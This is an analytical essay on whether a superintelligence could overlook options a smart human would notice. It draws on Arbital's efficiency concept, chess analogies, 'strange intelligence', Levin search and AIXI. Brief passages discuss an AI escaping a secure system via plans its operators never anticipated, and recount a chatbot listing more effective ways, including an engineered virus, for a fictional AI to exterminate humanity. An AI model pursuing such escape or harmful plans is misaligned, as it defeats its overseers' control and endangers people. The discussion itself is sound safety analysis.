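# Can a superintelligence be relied on never to overlook an option a smart human would notice?

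## What it means to overlook an option

To predict what a very capable AI system would do, people have to guess which courses of action it would think of. The question is most pressing for a superintelligence, roughly a machine that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking. Some writers hold that such a machine would notice anything a clever person could. Others reply that no one should assume this, and that the machine could still miss a plan that a person finds obvious.

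Different safety arguments assume different answers to this question. Many warnings assume that the system will find a way around a safeguard. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, says that a sufficiently capable agent would find any odd alternative to cooperation that a human could see. A safeguard that works only as long as the system fails to think of some trick relies on the opposite assumption.

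Suppose Ana has to be at a wedding 200 kilometres away by three in the afternoon, and the railway has just cancelled her train. She has four options. She could ask for a free lift from a cousin who is driving to the wedding and will pass through her town. She could take a coach that leaves from behind the station, charges a small fare and arrives in time. She could hire a car, which would be expensive. Or she could wait for the next train and miss the ceremony. If we score the options by how well they serve her purposes, the lift gets 10, the coach 9, the hired car 6 and the next train 2.

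### Four steps at which a plan can get lost

An option is a course of action open to an agent in a given situation, whether or not the agent has thought of it. Psychologists sometimes define it instead as a mental representation of a candidate for action, as Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) do in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*. On their definition, if Ana has missed her train and could take a coach, the coach is only a possibility until she thinks of it. They complain that most experiments on decision-making give people a ready-made list of options, such as a row of buttons to press, whereas Ana has to come up with the list herself.

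If Ana does not take the coach, it may be because she has no concept of one. If she grew up somewhere without long-distance coaches and has never heard of them, she will not think of taking one, however long she considers her journey. *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's philosophical study of what they call limited awareness, gives a historical example. The Icelanders who decided to build the country's first hydropower plant in 1904 did not, as far as anyone can tell, know that wind and sunlight could supply electricity in quantity.

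Ana may also have the concept but not think of the option. She has taken coaches all her life, but standing in a railway station with a suitcase, she thinks only of trains and cars. Steele and Stefánsson call this absent-mindedness. They class both absent-mindedness and missing concepts as limited awareness, because in either case the agent cannot factor the possibility into her decision as things stand, and they think the line between the two is blurry. A hint will often distinguish them, because hearing the word "coach" is enough if Ana already has the concept; otherwise somebody has to explain it.

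Failing to generate an option is normal and mostly harmless. As Kalis and colleagues observe, a person could do an almost infinite number of things at any moment, and nobody stuck at a station weighs buying seven cans of tomatoes against buying eight. The failure does harm only when the missing option was a good one. No later step can then make up for it, because Ana cannot compare or choose the coach if she has not thought of it.

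Or she thinks of the coach but evaluates it wrongly, perhaps because she remembers an old timetable and believes it gets in at five. Evaluation means estimating how good a candidate is, and in practice it overlaps with generation. Kalis and colleagues note that options tend to come to mind already looking attractive or unattractive, so a vague feeling that coaches are slow may put Ana off before she has looked anything up. Computer scientists build a deliberate version of this, called pruning, into search programs. The program skips a candidate when a quick estimate suggests that examining it isn't worth the computation.

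Finally, Ana may see that the coach is her best plan and still not take it, out of pride or indecision. In that case she hasn't overlooked it. Someone overlooks an option when they fail to choose it or weigh it properly because they never represented it, never generated it or misjudged it. But in all of these cases, a bystander on the platform sees only that Ana doesn't board the coach. Similarly, a system's failure to use an option is only weak evidence that the system never generated it.

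### Options and considerations

Ana can choose badly even when she has thought of all four plans. Suppose a marathon has closed the road to the church to private cars but not to coaches. The closure is a consideration, meaning a fact that bears on which option is better but is not itself an option. Knowing about the closure would make Ana prefer the coach to a lift in her cousin's car. If she doesn't know about it, she compares all four plans carefully but still takes the lift and misses the vows.

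The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Crucial considerations*, calls a consideration "crucial" only if taking it into account would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts. He gives the example of someone navigating by compass who has been trying to read the needle more accurately, then discovers that the needle may have swung round and no longer bears any relation to north. The walker was missing a fact about the compass itself and could have been heading in any direction the whole time.

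People often overlook options and considerations together. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist, modelled loosely on an episode in Australia in the 1920s, who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She thinks she can either release a moth that may eat the cactus or keep uprooting the plants by hand. She has overlooked at least one option, a chemical that targets the cactus, and also a consideration, that the moth might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. Oversights don't always end badly. In Australia, the moth did eradicate the cactus. In Iceland in 1904, decision-makers knew they could choose either hydropower or imported coal. They built the hydropower plant, which was arguably the right choice, without knowing one of the best reasons for it, that burning coal affects the climate.

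An agent that overlooks a consideration can misjudge its options however good it is at weighing facts, because it can only weigh the facts it has in mind. It can also miss a consideration because it lacks the relevant concept, as early industrialists did with the greenhouse effect. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin treat this as a real possibility for machines, noting that agents with bounded resources may fail to conceive of some relevant hypotheses at all. They ask what happens if an early general-purpose AI, under pressure to commit before its rivals do, binds itself to a policy and later becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed its choice.

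### Three claims of different strength

People who say that a superintelligence will not miss anything may have any of three claims in mind:

1. The enumeration claim: the system goes through every possibility.
2. The coverage claim: the system considers every option that a smart human would notice.
3. The performance claim: the system does at least as well as the best option that a smart human would notice.

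The enumeration claim is more often a background picture than a stated thesis. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, observe that people often assume, without spelling it out, that the power of a superintelligence would be practically unbounded. If the enumeration claim is true, the coverage claim is true as well, because whatever feasible plan a person notices is among the possibilities. (People also think of plans that are not feasible. Kalis and colleagues mention someone who decides to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* on a day when the museum is closed. A system that leaves such a plan off its list loses nothing.)

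The relation between the coverage claim and the performance claim is less obvious. Suppose Ana has a sensible friend who thinks about the problem for five minutes. The friend comes up with the coach, the hired car and the next train but doesn't know about the cousin, so the best option the friend notices is worth 9. Two AI systems plan the same journey.

| Plan | True value | Friend's estimate | System A's estimate | System B's estimate |
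|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift with the cousin | 10 | not considered | not considered | 10 |
| Coach | 9 | 9 | 4 | not considered |
| Hired car | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Next train | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Choice and its true value | | coach, 9 | hired car, 6 | lift, 10 |

System A considers everything that the friend considers, so on this journey it satisfies the coverage claim. But it relies on an outdated timetable, rates the coach at 4, and recommends the hired car. Ana ends up with 6 where her friend would have got her 9. Coverage doesn't guarantee performance, because a system can misjudge the options it considers. Even listing every option wouldn't guarantee a good choice, since a system that misjudges the coach could misjudge the lift too. To guarantee performance, the system must also evaluate its candidates well enough to pick something at least as good as the friend's best, and then act on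 that choice.

System B shows that a system can satisfy the performance claim without full coverage, where coverage is the share of the human's options that the system also considers. It finds the lift and gets Ana 10, which beats anything the friend thought of. But it misses the coach, which the friend saw at once, so its coverage is two out of three.

As long as the cousin is on his way, overlooking the coach does Ana no harm, and nobody could detect the oversight from the result. When his car breaks down, System B has only the hired car left, worth 6, while the friend puts Ana on the coach, worth 9.

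The missing plan can matter even before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the cousin cancels with probability *p*, always early enough for Ana to switch. System B has only the hired car as a fallback, so its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) + 6*p*, or 10 − 4*p*. This is below the friend's 9 when *p* is greater than one in four. A planner who knew about both the lift and the coach would have an expected value of 10 − *p*, which never falls below 9. An agent that stops looking once it has found a 10 therefore loses the value that a good second-best plan adds when the best plan is risky.

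A defender of the performance claim could answer that the claim covers every situation, including the morning when the cousin cancels, and that System B fails it. That seems fair, and it brings the two claims closer together. A system that never does worse than the friend must have a plan worth at least 9 whenever the lift falls through. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, which uses the term "instrumental efficiency" for performance of this kind, infers that the agent must be able to conceptualize any useful strategy that humans can. This does not strictly follow, because the system might find a fifth plan worth 9.5 without knowing that coaches exist. Still, it is reasonable to expect this ability if the claim is to hold across thousands of varied situations. But being able to conceptualize a plan is only the first step toward noticing it. A system could know all about coaches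 and never consider one because it already had the lift.

The coverage claim also needs to be stated more precisely than it usually is. Options come at different levels of detail, as Kalis and colleagues show with the example of a holiday, where someone first considers renting a cottage and then a cottage in France or in Germany. A system that considers "hire a car" may still miss the cheap hire desk at the hotel across the road, and whether it has overlooked an option depends on how finely one divides them up. The claim also depends on which humans the system is compared with. One friend with five minutes to think would be easy to match, but all the smart people in the world, each with different local knowledge, would together produce a far longer list, so a system that covers any one person's ideas might still miss some of theirs.

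### What the word "superintelligence" includes

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the usual definition of a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). Because of the word "virtually", a system could be worse than people at planning journeys and still qualify if it far exceeded them nearly everywhere else. Bostrom has also used a looser wording, quoted by Wilks (2019), which requires superiority only across "many very general cognitive domains".

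*Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a stricter definition, under which a superintelligence must, in every cognitive domain, either be significantly better than all humans or perform as well as possible, as in noughts and crosses. This rules out any domain in which people are better, but not obviously single misses. A domain is a class of problems, and a system can beat every human planner by a wide margin over a thousand journeys while overlooking the coach on one of them.

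Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that AI systems will have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within the same domain. Their main evidence is image recognition. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, and a program that otherwise identifies objects reliably will misidentify what it shows. They attribute this to architecture, since a process that works very differently from a human brain should be expected to fail in different places. The explanation is plausible, but image classifiers are far from superintelligence, and the argument does not establish how large the gaps would be in a far more capable system, or whether such a system could find and close them itself.

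One could also define "superintelligence" to exclude any system that misses an option a smart human would notice. No superintelligence would then overlook such an option, but it would be uncertain whether a given machine, however impressive, is a superintelligence.

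## The argument that a superior mind sees whatever a human sees

We can define the property separately from the word "superintelligence" and then ask which machines would have it. Arbital calls the property efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to you in a domain, such as chess or share prices, if it never makes a real error there that you could systematically predict. People who think a superintelligence would notice whatever humans notice usually think so because they expect it to be efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain.

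### Estimates and strategies

An efficient agent can still get things wrong. Arbital's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, which we should not expect even a superintelligence to know exactly. But it would be odd to predict that its guess will be 10 per cent too high, because the superintelligence could use the same reasoning that led us to that prediction and would already have lowered its guess. If *E* is the agent's estimate and *V* the true value, the agent is epistemically efficient relative to us when our best guess at *V* − *E* is always zero.

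The corresponding property for strategies is instrumental efficiency, and its definition amounts to an inequality. Write *U*(*s*) for how well a strategy *s* serves the agent's own preferences, and let *a* be the strategy that the agent picks. The agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if

*U*(*a*) ≥ *U*(*h*) for every strategy *h* that you can think of and that the agent could carry out.

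This is the performance claim in symbols. Arbital lets *U* stand for either the actual or the expected result. The claim is easier to defend for the expected result, since an agent that takes a good bet and loses hasn't overlooked anything. Because *U* measures results by the agent's preferences rather than ours, an efficient agent that wants something we don't may do things that look idiotic to us.

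Arbital also suggests imagining such an agent as a time machine that always produces whichever action best achieves the agent's goal. This image helps stop people from attributing human weaknesses to a machine. But a time machine doesn't have to think of options before comparing them, so anyone who reasons from this image has already assumed that the agent overlooks no option.

### When a strong player makes a bad move

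Efficiency is useful mainly because it lets us conclude that an agent won't follow a strategy if we can think of a better one. Arbital explains this with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone claims that the maximizer would follow strategy X, but we can think of a strategy Y that we expect to yield more paperclips. We can conclude that it won't follow X, though not that it will follow Y, because it may have found something better still. If it does follow X, then either Y has a flaw or X yields more than we thought.

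This follows directly from the inequality. An efficient agent that picks X must do at least as well with X as it would have done with Y, so our two estimates can't both be right. But the agent may instead be inefficient and have missed Y. The inference can't rule this out, because efficiency is one of its premises. It gives people a reason to doubt their own analysis only if they are already confident in the agent.

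Chess players reason this way about stronger opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* gives the example of a game against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, you look at the board again to see what you missed. Another page of the supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, applies the same reasoning to the chess program Stockfish 17. A weaker player can't predict its moves, since that would take equal skill, but can easily predict that it will win. When Stockfish makes a surprising move, the weaker player therefore learns something new about what follows from the rules of chess.

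*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* says the argument holds only when the gap in skill is large. An opponent who is only moderately better than you will usually win, but will also make some blunders that you correctly recognize.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the gap. Suppose you think that move Y is better than move X, and that you are right about such things 70 per cent of the time. Your opponent then plays X. If X really was the better move, assume that your opponent was sure to find it. If Y was better, let *e* be the probability that your opponent misses this and plays X anyway. The chance that you have caught a real mistake is

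0.7*e* / (0.7*e* + 0.3).

For a slightly stronger player at your club, *e* might be 0.2, which gives you about a one in three chance of being right. For Carlsen, *e* might be 0.005, and then your chance is about 1 per cent.

The relevant error rate in this formula is the opponent's rate in positions like the one on the board. A player can have a superb overall record and still have one type of position in which *e* is 0.5. In such a position you would be right about the mistake 54 per cent of the time. Superhuman Go programs have weaknesses of this sort. So anyone applying the inference to a superintelligence needs a reason to think that its error rate is low in every kind of situation, not just on average.

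### Markets, companies and route planners

Arbital concedes that nobody knows of an instrumentally efficient agent outside very limited domains. Programs play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never find it a better move by studying the board. The entry did not call chess programs efficient relative to humanity as a whole, because people still took seriously the idea that a human might have found a better move than the program. One commenter on the entry considers Google Maps as another example but rejects it, estimating a roughly 40 per cent chance that a route that looks stupid is in fact stupid.

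The stock market is a much larger example of epistemic efficiency. According to Arbital, anyone who claims to be able to reliably predict 10 per cent changes over a month in the share prices of America's largest companies is mistaken. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence* explains why with the example of an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he likes the Super Mario games. The people who sell him the shares at $14.81 have heard of Super Mario too. If no one in finance had heard of the games and the shares stood at a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy, pushing up the price. Everyone who trades on a piece of knowledge moves the price towards what that knowledge implies, until no one can make more money from it.

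Even so, people sometimes see what the market has missed. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some of their friends made good money by predicting how the COVID lockdowns would affect share prices before other investors did. They still regard the market as efficient, in the sense that you can't beat it in most stocks most of the time. That definition is reasonable for markets, but a superintelligence that was efficient only in this sense would nearly always notice what we notice and occasionally miss something enormous that a few attentive people had seen coming.

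The argument also needs an example of choosing between courses of action, and the market example doesn't provide one because a share price is only an estimate. Arbital points out that nobody could spend a hundred million dollars on trading to get the market to design a nuclear power plant at least as good as any that people could have suggested beforehand. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* adds that no known method combines many people's strategic skill into an instrumentally efficient body, as prediction markets try to do with forecasts.

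Companies employ many clever people and have a fairly clear goal. Yet a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had recognized as a mistake for years. The investors knew better than the company, but the mistake continued because they had no way to profit from correcting it.

Prices respond to what people know more readily than companies do. A trader who knows something about Nintendo can act on it and move the price within seconds, whereas an investor who knows that a chief executive is hopeless mostly can't do anything. A single mind has no traders to bring what it knows into its decisions. Whether a machine behaves more like the price or more like the company depends on whether its knowledge reaches its decisions when it matters. Greater intelligence would presumably help with this, but it isn't the same as knowing more.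 Ana, in the railway station, knows what a coach is but doesn't think of taking one.

### What a mind could think of and what it would think of

The argument relies on the premise that any thought open to us is open to a superior mind. "Open" might mean that the mind could have the thought at all, or that it would have the thought when it was useful. Ana's case illustrates the difference, because she could think of the coach but doesn't.

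Thane Ruthenis argues for the weaker of these readings in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay that treats general intelligence as something a system either has or lacks. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, while a machine that falls just short of the standard can't. Ruthenis thinks human understanding is universal in a similar way. People make sense of complicated things by grouping their parts, so that a series of chess moves becomes a strategy and a mass of traders becomes a market, and there seems to be no kind of system they can't understand this way. Limited working memory holds them back, but pen and paper help. If a machine has the same general ability, no concept that people can grasp is permanently beyond it.

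One objection from commenters under the essay is that even extremely simple devices are Turing-complete, and that being able to run any program doesn't make it easy to find the one you need. Ruthenis replies that general intelligence requires not just Turing-completeness but also the ability to plan with a newly formed concept without practising first. Suppose you forgot noughts and crosses entirely, and someone told you the rules and gave you an hour to think. You would soon work out that the centre square is a good move, and you would easily beat an opponent who moved at random.

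Another commenter asks how we would know if there were things humans couldn't understand. Ruthenis had suggested that if there were, we would see octopuses, for example, carrying out successful plans that we could never make sense of, and we don't. That is some evidence against such things existing, though it comes only from behaviour that people have noticed and studied.

Even if Ruthenis is right about everything, a superintelligence could still overlook options. Humans would then be universal too, meaning that they can acquire any concept, and they overlook options constantly. The Icelanders who built a hydropower plant in 1904 could have learned how a nuclear reactor works if someone had explained it, but nobody had the concept yet. A universal mind may lack a concept it could acquire, or have the concept and not think of using it at a given moment.

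Ruthenis accepts something close to this about people, who aren't generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating and whose instincts often override their reasoning. In a footnote, Ruthenis imagines a machine with the same limitation. One AI can rewrite its own mental routines, but a second AI sits on top of it and deletes the routine for flawless programming in Python whenever the first one creates it. The first AI is fully generally intelligent, but the system as a whole still lacks this skill. Nobody would build exactly this, but the training of a real system might less deliberately discourage whole lines of thought.

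### Asking what a person would notice

There is a more direct argument that a superintelligence would notice what a smart human notices, and not only that it could. A system that can model people well can predict which options a smart person in its position would notice and add them to its list, without having to think as people do.

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to this argument in discussing the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Ultron, a supposedly brilliant AI, sets out to exterminate humanity by attaching rockets to a city, lifting it into the sky and dropping it. The supplement asks whether a dangerously smart AI would fail to see better plans that a large part of the audience could see. It describes asking GPT-4o, a chatbot from OpenAI, in December 2024 what Ultron's plan was and then whether more effective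 methods were available. GPT-4o produced a long list that included an engineered virus. The supplement anticipates the objection that GPT-4o got the idea from the internet, and replies that Ultron could have read the internet too.

The example shows that a modest system can easily come up with the relevant ideas. But GPT-4o had help with the hardest part, because the people asking had already noticed that Ultron's plan was bad and asked for alternatives. An agent pursuing its own plan has to decide for itself when to stop and look for others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a dangerous AI to do this routinely, and for a plan as large as Ultron's it would be strange if it didn't. It is less clear that a system would do so for each of the thousands of small choices that go into a plan.

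By a rough estimate, the system would need to simulate only a few smart people to catch an obvious plan, but many to catch one that only an unusual person would see. If a share *p* of smart people would think of a plan within five minutes, and the system simulates *k* such people independently, the chance that none of them mentions the plan is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a plan that occurs to one person in five, twenty simulated people reduce the chance of a miss to about 1 per cent. For a plan that occurs to one person in a hundred, twenty would miss it 82 per cent of the time, and it would take about 300 to bring this down to 5 per cent.

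But the simulations wouldn't be fully independent, because they would all come from the same model of what people are like. If that model is wrong about something, simulating more people won't help. It also won't supply missing local knowledge. Ana's friend thinks of the coach at once because she takes it every week, and a system can't predict that she will mention it unless it knows about the coach or her habits. A cooperative system could phone the friend and ask, but a system keeping its plans secret could not.

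Finally, the system still has to evaluate what a simulated person suggests, and it may reject a good suggestion. System A, the planner with the outdated timetable, could simulate twenty friends who all suggest the coach and still reject the idea every time.

### A proof from predictable error

One commenter under Arbital's entry offers a proof that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. If it made an error that humans could predict, it could predict the error too, because a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting how its own predictions will go wrong. But an AI that knew it had a bias would correct it, so the error can't exist.

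The proof's use of "by definition" depends on a large assumption. Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, and predicting one's own errors might be one of the exceptions. Yudkowsky's stricter definition allows no such exceptions, but it does allow single misses, and one miss is enough to invalidate the proof. A forecaster who picks the winner in 95 races out of 100 is better than one who picks it in 80, but the weaker forecaster may still be right about some of the five races that the stronger one gets wrong. The proof reaches a contradiction only if we assume that the superintelligence predicts every one of its errors that any human can predict, and anyone who doubts the conclusion would doubt that assumption too.

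The claim that an AI would correct any bias it knew about is more plausible, especially when the error is a number. System A rates the coach at 4 when its true value is 9. If it learns that its old timetables always make it rate coaches five points too low, it can add five points to every coach's rating. People couldn't exploit or even observe such a bias for long in a system that kept track of its own results.

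System B, by contrast, never thought of the coach, so when the cousin's car breaks down it is left with the hired car, worth 6. Suppose it learns, correctly and perhaps unaided, that in situations like this its list usually leaves out a plan worth three points more. But it can't get Ana to the wedding by adding three points to the hired car's score. It has to find the missing plan, and it can know that a plan is missing without knowing what it is.

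So an agent can correctly predict that it will fall short and still do so. System B's estimates are sound, so if somebody asked it whether a coach would get Ana there in time, it would say yes. But nobody asks, and it never considers the question on its own.

A defender of the proof can reply that System B now has a good reason to keep looking, and that a superintelligence could search for longer and in more places than any person. This is true, and it would surely find many plans that it had missed at first. But this reply replaces a proof that a predictable error is impossible with an expectation that more searching will find the missing plan before the search stops being worthwhile. Since no agent can search everything, how reasonable that expectation is depends on how the system searches.

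### Minds with gaps in odd places

In all the arguments above, the superior mind is ahead of us in every respect. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this picture comes from treating intelligence as a single quantity that apes, people and machines have more or less of. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each should count. One index might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally sensible index might give it a very different figure. If ability isn't one quantity, success on a thousand tasks doesn't show that a system will succeed on the next one.

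However, a machine could be better than people at every kind of task even if no single score measures how much better it is overall. If one athlete runs faster, jumps higher and throws further than another, she is better at all three, and we don't need to decide how much each event counts. So rejecting a single scale doesn't by itself give us a reason to expect gaps in the machine's abilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel separately predict these gaps. They think people will probably go on outperforming AI systems in some respects as long as the systems have a different architecture from ours, even when the systems are extremely good at most of what professors and graduate students take pride in. They cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on image classifiers that had been fooled by doctored pictures. The classifiers were responding consistently to features of the pictures that people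 can't see. On this account, a classifier gets an obvious picture wrong because it relies on information that we lack and gives too little weight to what is plain to us. A planner that worked the same way would find strategies that no person would have thought of but miss one that a child would suggest.

A superintelligence might look for its own gaps, and when people find obvious failures, developers can add them to the training data. The system could also consider what a person would notice, which would help most where its own way of thinking is strange. But these remedies only work on gaps that someone has thought to look for. A system with an unfamiliar architecture will have others that nobody has found yet, and its excellent record elsewhere would make people slow to suspect them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that such failures wouldn't show that the system lacks general intelligence,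 just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it.

One can also argue that any mind will make mistakes. Agents learn how to do things largely by trying and failing, and a system that attempts something radically new has no earlier failures to learn from. A superintelligence would spend much of its time on such problems, so it would keep making mistakes, perhaps with technology powerful enough to make them catastrophic.

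It is debatable how much trial and error a superintelligence would need. People avoid repeating many failures by reading about them, and there may be a great deal in existing data that nobody has yet put together. A system could also practise in simulations, which can need surprisingly little data because a million identical parts can share the same few parameters. But a simulation evaluates a plan the system already has and doesn't supply one it never thought of.

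A superintelligence could make mistakes at the frontier of physics and still be efficient, because efficiency excludes only the errors that people could have predicted. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a mistake, but a chimpanzee couldn't have pointed it out. Showing that a superintelligence might overlook what a smart human would notice requires mistakes of the kind that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe, which are obvious to us but which the system doesn't notice.

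### Whether danger requires efficiency

Another commenter under Arbital's entry says that very few arguments about superintelligence rest on epistemic efficiency, because the systems under discussion are usually smarter than humans in some ways rather than in every way. The commenter argues that when a system becomes smarter in every way, only the difficulty people have in doing anything useful changes in kind, while the safety problem and the economic value of AI do not. Efficiency is therefore enough to produce many of the effects that people associate with superintelligence, but it is necessary for almost none of them.

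The same commenter thinks that assuming efficiency makes the safety problem easier, and is willing to assume, at least as a first step, that an AI is epistemically efficient relative to an average college graduate. The commenter doesn't explain why this would help, but presumably designers could then stop worrying that the system will misunderstand its instructions in ways an average graduate wouldn't.

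A defender of the entry argues that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and that it is a quick answer to people who say an AI will do X when they can think of something better themselves. But the defender concedes that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered".

The concession seems right, and it affects what we should conclude from a machine's mistakes. An AI trying to escape a secure computer system needs only one plan that works. Even if it overlooks the plan its operators worry about most, it may have several others that never occurred to them. It could then escape even though the operators are correct that it isn't efficient relative to them.

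## Exhaustive enumeration and what a limited agent can guarantee

The enumeration claim is that a system goes through every possible plan. Computers can do this for small problems, such as working through every possible game of noughts and crosses, which takes a program almost no time. But even a journey like Ana's has too many possible plans for this, so the claim is stronger than it can sound.

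### How fast plans multiply

Suppose a planner can take any of 20 actions at each step, such as phoning the cousin, asking at the ticket office or walking to the coach stop. There are then 400 plans of two steps and 20^*n* plans of *n* steps. The table shows how long a computer would need to examine them all at a million plans a second.

| Steps in the plan | Number of plans | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
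| 5 | 3.2 million | 3 seconds |
| 10 | about 10^13 | 118 days |
| 15 | about 3 × 10^19 | about a million years |
| 20 | about 10^26 | over 3 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps little, because each extra step multiplies the work by 20. In the same 118 days, a computer a million times faster could look 14 steps ahead instead of 10. And 20 is a low estimate of the actions available to someone in a town with a phone and some money.

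A machine could be far better than people at planning and still be unable to list every plan. Some people conclude from the rapid growth in possibilities that greater intelligence soon stops helping. According to Sotala's summary in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, they argue that the world is so unpredictable that an agent would need exponentially more resources to evaluate a vastly growing number of possibilities. Sotala replies that even if prediction has limits, people may be nowhere near them.

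A planner can also find the best plan without listing them all. A road map with ten thousand junctions contains too many routes to list, but a route planner finds the shortest one quickly by recording only the shortest way to reach each junction. This works because the distance remaining from a junction doesn't depend on how the driver got there. Plans that involve other people often lack this property. Whether the cousin will give Ana a lift may depend on what she said to him an hour ago, so the planner would have to keep track of their conversation as well as her location.

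Nobody can tell just by looking at a problem whether it has a shortcut. Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that mathematicians once universally believed that the work needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their length. When Andrei Kolmogorov challenged people to prove this, Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method. So although the table shows that a machine can't examine every long plan, the machine might still find the best one through a shortcut.

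Even with a complete list, the machine would still have to predict how each plan would turn out. Heninger and Johnson point out that after about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place. Tiny errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially, so more intelligence can't extend the forecast by much. But this limits people at least as much as machines, so it is no reason to expect a person to notice a good plan that a machine has misjudged.

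### Running every program at once

Computer scientists have designed methods that, in theory, enumerate everything. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two methods for solving the same problem, where we don't know which is faster. If we run both at once, each at half speed, we will have the answer in at most twice the time the faster one would take alone.

Levin search, invented by Leonid Levin, divides computing time among all possible computer programs. A program *n* bits long gets a share 2^−*n* of the time, so each extra bit halves a program's share. The shares add up to no more than one, provided that no program is the opening part of another. The search checks each candidate solution the programs produce and stops as soon as one passes. The problem must therefore be one whose solutions are easy to check, such as colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbouring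 countries match.

If some program of *n* bits would solve the problem in time *T*, Levin search solves it in a time of roughly

2^*n* × *T*.

*The New AI* notes that the factor 2^*n* depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. So for any map-colouring program, however ingenious, Levin search is slower by at most a fixed factor, even on enormous maps, and it doesn't need anybody to have thought of that program.

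But the fixed factor is enormous. For a program of 100 bits, which is only as much information as a dozen characters of text, it is about 10^30. If the program would take one second, Levin search would take about 4 × 10^22 years. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a factor twice as large for an ordinary computer, which has to run the programs in turn rather than all at once. Marcus Hutter found a more general algorithm that avoids this multiplication but adds an even larger fixed delay.

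Levin doubts that these factors have to be so large. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and every wasted bit doubles the search time, so a language that expresses useful programs very concisely would make the search far quicker. He suspects that human brains have something like this built in. He reasons that they evolved for jumping about in trees and yet proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must be able to guess efficiently on problems that evolution never prepared them for. He calls this "just a feeling", and the mathematical question behind it is still open. If he is right, a machine might well guess at least as efficiently as we do. But it would then find good plans early by guessing well, without having looked at all the others.

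### An ideal agent that never tries the coach

A planner can't check a journey the way Levin search checks a coloured map, because the planner may not know the facts that determine whether the coach will arrive in time. Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, deals with this by enumerating possible worlds as well as possible actions.

AIXI acts in a series of steps. At each step it takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, which consists of an observation and a reward *r* between 0 and 1. A possible world is any computer program that takes in the agent's actions and puts out percepts. The agent doesn't know which program it is living in, so it gives each program *p* a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, just as Levin search does. The weight of a sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions, is then

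ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|),

where |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits and the sum runs over every program that would respond to those actions with those percepts.

To choose an action, AIXI works out the value *V* of its situation after the history *h*, meaning everything that has happened so far. If its life has a fixed number of steps and all rewards count equally, we can write this as

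*V*(*h*) = max over *a* of Σ ξ(*e* | *h*, *a*) × [*r* + *V*(*h*, *a*, *e*)],

where the sum runs over every percept *e* that might come next, and *V* is zero once the last step is over. In words, AIXI considers each action it could take and everything that might happen as a result. It adds the immediate reward to the value of carrying on as well as possible from there, and takes an average weighted by probability. Then it takes the action with the highest average.

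No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. But as defined mathematically, AIXI considers every sequence of actions in every world that a computer could simulate, so one might expect it to overlook nothing.

However, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI can get stuck following almost any policy, including mediocre ones. AIXI's prior, the weights it gives to possible worlds before it sees any evidence, depends on the programming language in which we measure the programs, and AIXI's definition doesn't specify a language.

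Suppose an agent of AIXI's type makes a journey like Ana's every week. Divide the earlier scores by ten, so that waiting for the next train earns a reward of 0.2 and taking the coach earns 0.9. Leike and Hutter's construction would add one world to the agent's prior. In this world, everything is normal as long as the agent waits for the train, but if it ever does anything else, it goes to what they call hell, where its reward is zero forever.

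Suppose the prior gives the special world ten times the weight of all the ordinary worlds together. The agent then believes there is only a 1 in 11 chance that it can safely take the coach, so it values the coach at 0.9/11, or about 0.08. Waiting is worth 0.2 in either kind of world. So the agent waits, and it will wait again the following week. It never discovers its mistake, because an agent that always waits for the train has the same experiences in both kinds of world.

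Such an agent can do worse than random guessing. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent must predict a series of zeros and ones. With the wrong prior, AIXI follows a policy that gets only a third of its predictions right, although it could get half right by tossing a coin.

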